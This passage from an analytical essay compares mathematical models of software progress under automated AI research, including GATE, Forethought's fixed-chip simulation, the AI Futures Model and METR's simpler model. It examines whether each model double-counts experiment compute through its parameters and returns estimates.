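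An appendix that adds labor gives it a weight of 0.67, apparently by mistake, since that was the weight on compute in Ho and Whitfill's work. Switching the weight to compute would barely change the result. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, halving its growth would slow the growth of time horizons by 42 percent with the 0.67 weight on labor and by 47 percent with it on compute.

### Models with research spending or many tasks

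Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 covers much more of the economy, including hardware research, spending on chips and partial automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes a short account of how it works. The model divides research into many tasks, and research input depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute that runs the AI systems and experiment compute. In the notation used here,

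$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\,R(f,\,K,\,K_{\text{inf}})^{\lambda},$$

where *f* is the automated share. Software efficiency then multiplies training compute to give effective compute. This account doesn't settle whether *A* multiplies experiment compute too, or which input series lies behind the returns, so it can't show whether the model is consistent.

The AI Futures Project describes Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, in the same terms. But GATE's own equation for software progress has no experiment compute:

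$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda},$$

where *I* is yearly spending on software research in dollars. Epoch AI chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. It sets the starting value at $5 billion by multiplying 50,000 researchers by a salary of $100,000, on the grounds that researchers' effort is the main driver of better algorithms at present.

That starting value looks far too low compared with Epoch AI's later estimate that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. But the error matters little, because the constant θ is set to match the current pace of progress. The growth of spending and the returns to it matter more.

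Epoch AI takes returns of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' estimates for several kinds of software, and a λ of about 0.4 from their work on the chess program Stockfish. This gives a β of 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. Epoch AI then multiplies λ by 0.35, because an increase in spending raises the amount of research labor by a smaller proportion. The final λ is 0.14, so a doubling of spending eventually produces 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, doublings of *A*. (One table in the paper has a default λ of 0.0625 with 0.14 as the lower bound. The table for hardware has the two numbers the other way round, so this is probably a misprint.)

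The reduction makes sense for researchers, whose pay rises when companies compete for them, but not for experiments, because chips get cheaper. GATE calculates how fast chips get cheaper and sets the cost of a unit of effective compute at 1/(*HA*), where *H* is the number of FLOP per dollar of hardware. But neither *H* nor *A* lowers the cost of research in the software equation, so a million dollars counts as the same input in every year.

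GATE doesn't count cheaper experiments twice, because the simulation makes no further adjustment for them. Its larger omission is that a dollar buys more and more research labor once AI systems do the research, which didn't happen in the years used for the estimate. In GATE, software progress still affects research spending through economic growth, but it doesn't directly increase the research labor each dollar buys.

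The low returns also make past progress hard to reproduce. GATE starts with software efficiency growing at 0.7 a year in log terms. To sustain that rate, spending would have to grow at 0.32 × 0.7/0.14 = 1.6 a year, or about fivefold. If spending grew at 1.15, like OpenAI's research inputs, software growth would settle at about 0.5. According to the AI Futures Project, neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model claims to model progress after full automation well.

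### Fixed chips after full automation

The simulation that Davidson and Houlden built for Forethought starts when AI systems have taken over all AI research. Its central equation is

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\left(K^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\lambda}, \qquad L \propto A,$$

with *K* constant. The median values are ε = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Combining the powers of *A* gives an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05, so at first each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last.

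Forethought reports an *r* of 1.2, where *r* is λ(1 − ε)/β. This is a feedback ratio because it already includes the weight on labor, 1 − ε. Without that weight, λ/β is 2.4. Forethought draws *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and finds about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates. In each run, *r* falls as software approaches an assumed limit. Starting from the median value, *r* drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit on a log scale.

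The median comes from a series of adjustments to the computer-vision estimate.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Vision estimate, counting only researchers | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

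The step from 1.4 to 2.8 follows from how Forethought measures software. One doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, so labor is proportional to *A* by definition. Better training algorithms can produce smarter researchers instead of more of them, and Forethought judges that doubling training efficiency is worth about two such doublings.

The step from 4 to 3 is the discount for fixed experiment compute. Forethought reasons that growing compute helped progress by letting researchers run more GPT-3-sized experiments. However, it considers experiments close to the size of the largest models more important, and the number of those didn't grow because the largest models also needed more compute. It adds that post-training depends less on experiments.

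With the simulation's equal weights, the Cobb-Douglas correction for fixed chips would cut *r* by a quarter if compute had grown only a third as fast as researchers in log terms. A rough estimate is that compute grew at least twice as fast as researchers, in which case *r* should fall by at least two thirds, from 4 to about 1.3 or lower. No discount would be needed if the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

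Forethought's discount is a compromise between the raw and the frontier-relative measures. The simulation holds *K* constant in physical terms, which is consistent with either measure as long as the frontier run stays the same size. But if the raw measure is the right one, *r* should be lower.

How much lower depends on the next step in the table, which removes the benefit of easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. Forethought multiplies *r* by 9/16 because efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of image recognition, but every 9 months in Epoch AI's broader vision data.

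A full correction for raw compute arguably includes this benefit already, since access to new scales is one benefit of the extra chips. Without the separate adjustment, *r* would fall from 1.3 to about 0.9 after the final discount for approaching the limits of software. With the same threefold margin on either side, the chance of acceleration would fall from about 60 percent to about 45 percent. Applying both corrections in full would lower *r* to about 0.5 and the chance to about 20 percent.

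The ratio of the two doubling times, 9/16 or about 0.56, is also a rough estimate of κ, because it compares efficiency gains at a low, fixed level of capability with gains closer to the frontier. It falls in the middle of the range from other evidence, although the doubling times come from different methods and periods.

If the simulation let better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs but kept the same β, it would count that effect twice. In Forethought's units, a κ of ½ for training efficiency becomes ¼, because each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software. With this adjustment, the exponent on *A* would rise by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075, and each doubling would take 8 percent less time than the last, instead of 3 percent less.

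One variant of the simulation omits some experiments that the frontier-relative measure would count. As progress speeds up, the laboratory has to train new models faster, so it uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. The variant accounts for the gains used this way, but not for the extra near-frontier experiments that shorter runs on the same chips would allow. Forethought finds that retraining barely changes its results, so the omission probably matters little unless progress speeds up many times over.

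Forethought's main results also depend less on *r* than the attention to it suggests. At the start of the simulation, AI systems suddenly supply far more labor, which speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Even if *r* is below 1, progress therefore starts fast and slows gradually. This helps explain why Forethought finds a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year but only a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

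### Better experiments instead of cheaper ones

The AI Futures Model starts from the present, with human researchers and growing compute, and continues past full automation. Its equation for software progress can be written as

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\,V X, \qquad X = \left(wK^{\zeta\rho}+(1-w)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

*X* is the rate at which the company completes experiments. It depends on experiment compute *K* and coding labor *L*, and *w* is the weight on compute. By default, ρ is −0.155, which makes compute and coding mild complements, with σ of about 0.87. The exponent ζ, 0.65 by default, reflects diminishing returns to compute. *V* is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

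The model uses raw experiment compute, which is a fixed share of the company's physical compute. Better algorithms raise effective training compute, which makes AI systems better at coding and research taste, but they don't multiply *K*.

The AI Futures Project emphasizes taste because it expects taste to be the main source of any self-sustaining acceleration. Once coding labor is abundant, the company runs short of experiment compute, and further improvements in coding help less and less. If taste rises in proportion to $A^m$, *X* is at its ceiling, and chips are fixed, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to $A^{m-\beta}$, so progress speeds up only if *m* is greater than β.

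The AI Futures Project calls this outcome a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38 percent of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only factor.

Taste has the same mathematical effect as a reduction in the compute per experiment. When compute is the bottleneck, research input is proportional to

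$$A^mK^{\zeta} = \left(A^{m/\zeta}K\right)^{\zeta},$$

which is an adjusted measure with a pass-through of *m*/ζ. This makes sense because an experiment that teaches twice as much is worth as much as two ordinary ones. But adding taste to a raw β isn't a double count. In the past, better algorithms didn't make human researchers' judgment any better, so the effect begins only when AI systems take over that judgment.

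Cheaper experiments did help in the past. Leaving them out would be harmless under the Cobb-Douglas form, but this model treats coding and compute as complements, so experiments matter more once they become the bottleneck than they did before. If compute supplied a share *s* of past growth in *X* at the margin, a consistent adjustment adds

$$\kappa\zeta(1-s)$$

to the long-run exponent on *A*. For illustration, take β = 1. The median slowdown of 20 percent then implies *m* of about 0.79 and an exponent of −0.21. With κ = ½ and *s* = ½, the adjustment adds 0.16 and removes most of the slowdown. With a β of 2, the exponent would only rise from −0.42 to −0.25. By this calculation, which isn't the AI Futures Project's own, its model somewhat underestimates progress when compute is the bottleneck, provided that β comes from raw data.

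The available description doesn't identify the data used to estimate β. The AI Futures Project calls its estimate of how readily research turns into better software fairly aggressive. If β was estimated from the growth of the model's own research input, with compute in FLOP, β is consistent with that input, apart from the effect of complementarity.

Another parameter describes how much progress would slow if researchers had a tenth of the experiment compute. In interviews for the earlier AI 2027 forecast, researchers expected to progress about 40 percent more slowly. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, this implies that one percent more compute raises the pace of progress by 0.22 percent, since $10^{-0.22}$ is about 0.6. Forethought's median values imply a 0.3 percent increase for one percent more compute, and a 50 percent slowdown with a tenth of the compute.

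The question is useful for setting the weight on experiments, but not for deciding how to count them. It is about a sudden loss of compute, with today's algorithms and frontier model unchanged. All three measures would fall to a tenth, because they differ only when algorithms or frontier models change. To estimate κ, an interviewer would have to ask how much compute last year's experiments would need with this year's methods.

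The AI 2027 model had only labor as an input to software progress. The new model added experiment compute, which delayed the predicted date of fully automated coding by about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks the new model may be too pessimistic about progress after that point, because companies with abundant AI labor could move to research that needs less compute.

### A simpler model with unfinished automation

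METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a smaller relative of the AI Futures Model, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. It returns to the Cobb-Douglas form and assumes that AI systems never automate quite all of AI research. With *f* as the automated share,

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\left[K^{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

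Dividing by 1 − *f* applies Amdahl's law. If AI systems do 90 percent of the work almost instantly, people only have to do the remaining tenth, so the same staff can do ten times as much. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as log *A* increases.

If that curve is the standard logistic one, the labor multiplier has a simple form:

$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1+\left(\frac{A}{A_{1/2}}\right)^{v},$$

where $A_{1/2}$ is the efficiency at which AI systems do half the work and *v* is the steepness of the curve. Labor therefore hardly responds to *A* at first and eventually grows in proportion to $A^v$. With fixed chips, progress would accelerate in the long run if λ(1 − ε)*v* exceeded β. Automation can lead to acceleration in this model even though it never reaches 100 percent.

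Because the model is Cobb-Douglas, METR can make such a forecast without determining κ, as long as β comes from data that uses the same measure of compute as the simulation.

### Algorithms that improve both inputs

Forecasters can also give *A* a separate exponent for each input. In a simple model for constant compute,

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\left[(A^{\kappa}K)^{\varepsilon}(A^{\delta}L)^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\lambda},$$

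where δ measures how much better algorithms increase the work that AI researchers do on the same chips. With *K* and *L* fixed, progress accelerates if

$$\lambda\left[\kappa\varepsilon+\delta(1-\varepsilon)\right] > \beta.$$

Separating the exponents clarifies what each one means, but it also makes double counting easy. Evidence on β usually comes from studies of other industries or from raw inputs to AI research, and a β based on that evidence is inconsistent with a κ above zero. δ doesn't have this problem, because discoveries rarely made researchers more productive before AI systems began doing research alongside them.

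The difference is large enough to determine whether a forecast shows acceleration. With Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI inputs and λ = 1, the raw β is about 1.04, and a consistent forecast shows acceleration only if δ is above 3.2. If the forecaster keeps that β but adds full pass-through, a δ of 1.1 is enough. Forethought judges that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labor, which corresponds to a δ of 2. At that value, only the forecast that combines the raw β with full pass-through shows acceleration.

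Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback to a network of research sectors. In the notation used here, each sector *i* has its own equation,

$$g_{A_i} = \theta_iA_i^{-\beta_i}R_i^{\lambda_i},$$

and its research input $R_i$ can rise when technology improves in other sectors or when economic output grows and pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity, meaning growth that would become infinite at a finite date, within six years.

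Part of the feedback behind that result comes from higher output financing more research, so it isn't a forecast for a fixed supply of chips. It also leaves open how experiment compute enters the model and whether better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Davidson and colleagues report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That argument is about labor, so a model still needs to use one measure of compute throughout.

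### Comparing the models

| Model | Unit of experiment compute | Source of the returns | Does *A* multiply experiment compute? | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | FLOP | Past growth of time horizons and compute | No | Consistent |
| Full Takeoff Model | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| *GATE* | None; total research spending in dollars | Mostly counts of researchers, with a discount for spending | No | No double count, but omits cheaper AI labor |
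| Forethought | Physical compute, constant | Count of vision researchers, with adjustments | No | Consistent under a mostly frontier-relative view; *r* too high under the raw measure |
| AI Futures Model | Physical compute | Data behind β unsettled | No | Consistent if β comes from raw data, but may under-count when compute is scarce |
| METR | Unsettled | Unsettled | No separate term | Consistent if β uses the same measure |
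| Constant-compute model | Physical compute times a power of *A* | Left to the user | Yes | Double-counts if β comes from raw data |
| Davidson and colleagues | Unsettled | Trends in AI progress; input measure unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Modelers could check for a double count by running their equations on past years, when researchers were human and compute was growing. Forethought's simulation begins after automation, but its exponents also imply a pace of software progress for earlier years. It uses an *r* of 1.7 before discounting for the approach to software's limits. With OpenAI's staff growing at 0.85 a year and its compute at 1.3, this value implies that software should have doubled about every 2.3 months. Forethought assumes a doubling time of 3 months, which would require an *r* of about 1.3.

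That is a modest mismatch, given how rough the inputs are. If the same simulation also reduced the compute needed per experiment, with a κ of ½ and no increase in β, it would imply that software had doubled every 1.3 months. With full pass-through, it would imply a doubling about every ten days. A forecaster who looked only at the years after automation would have no historical record to compare with these figures.
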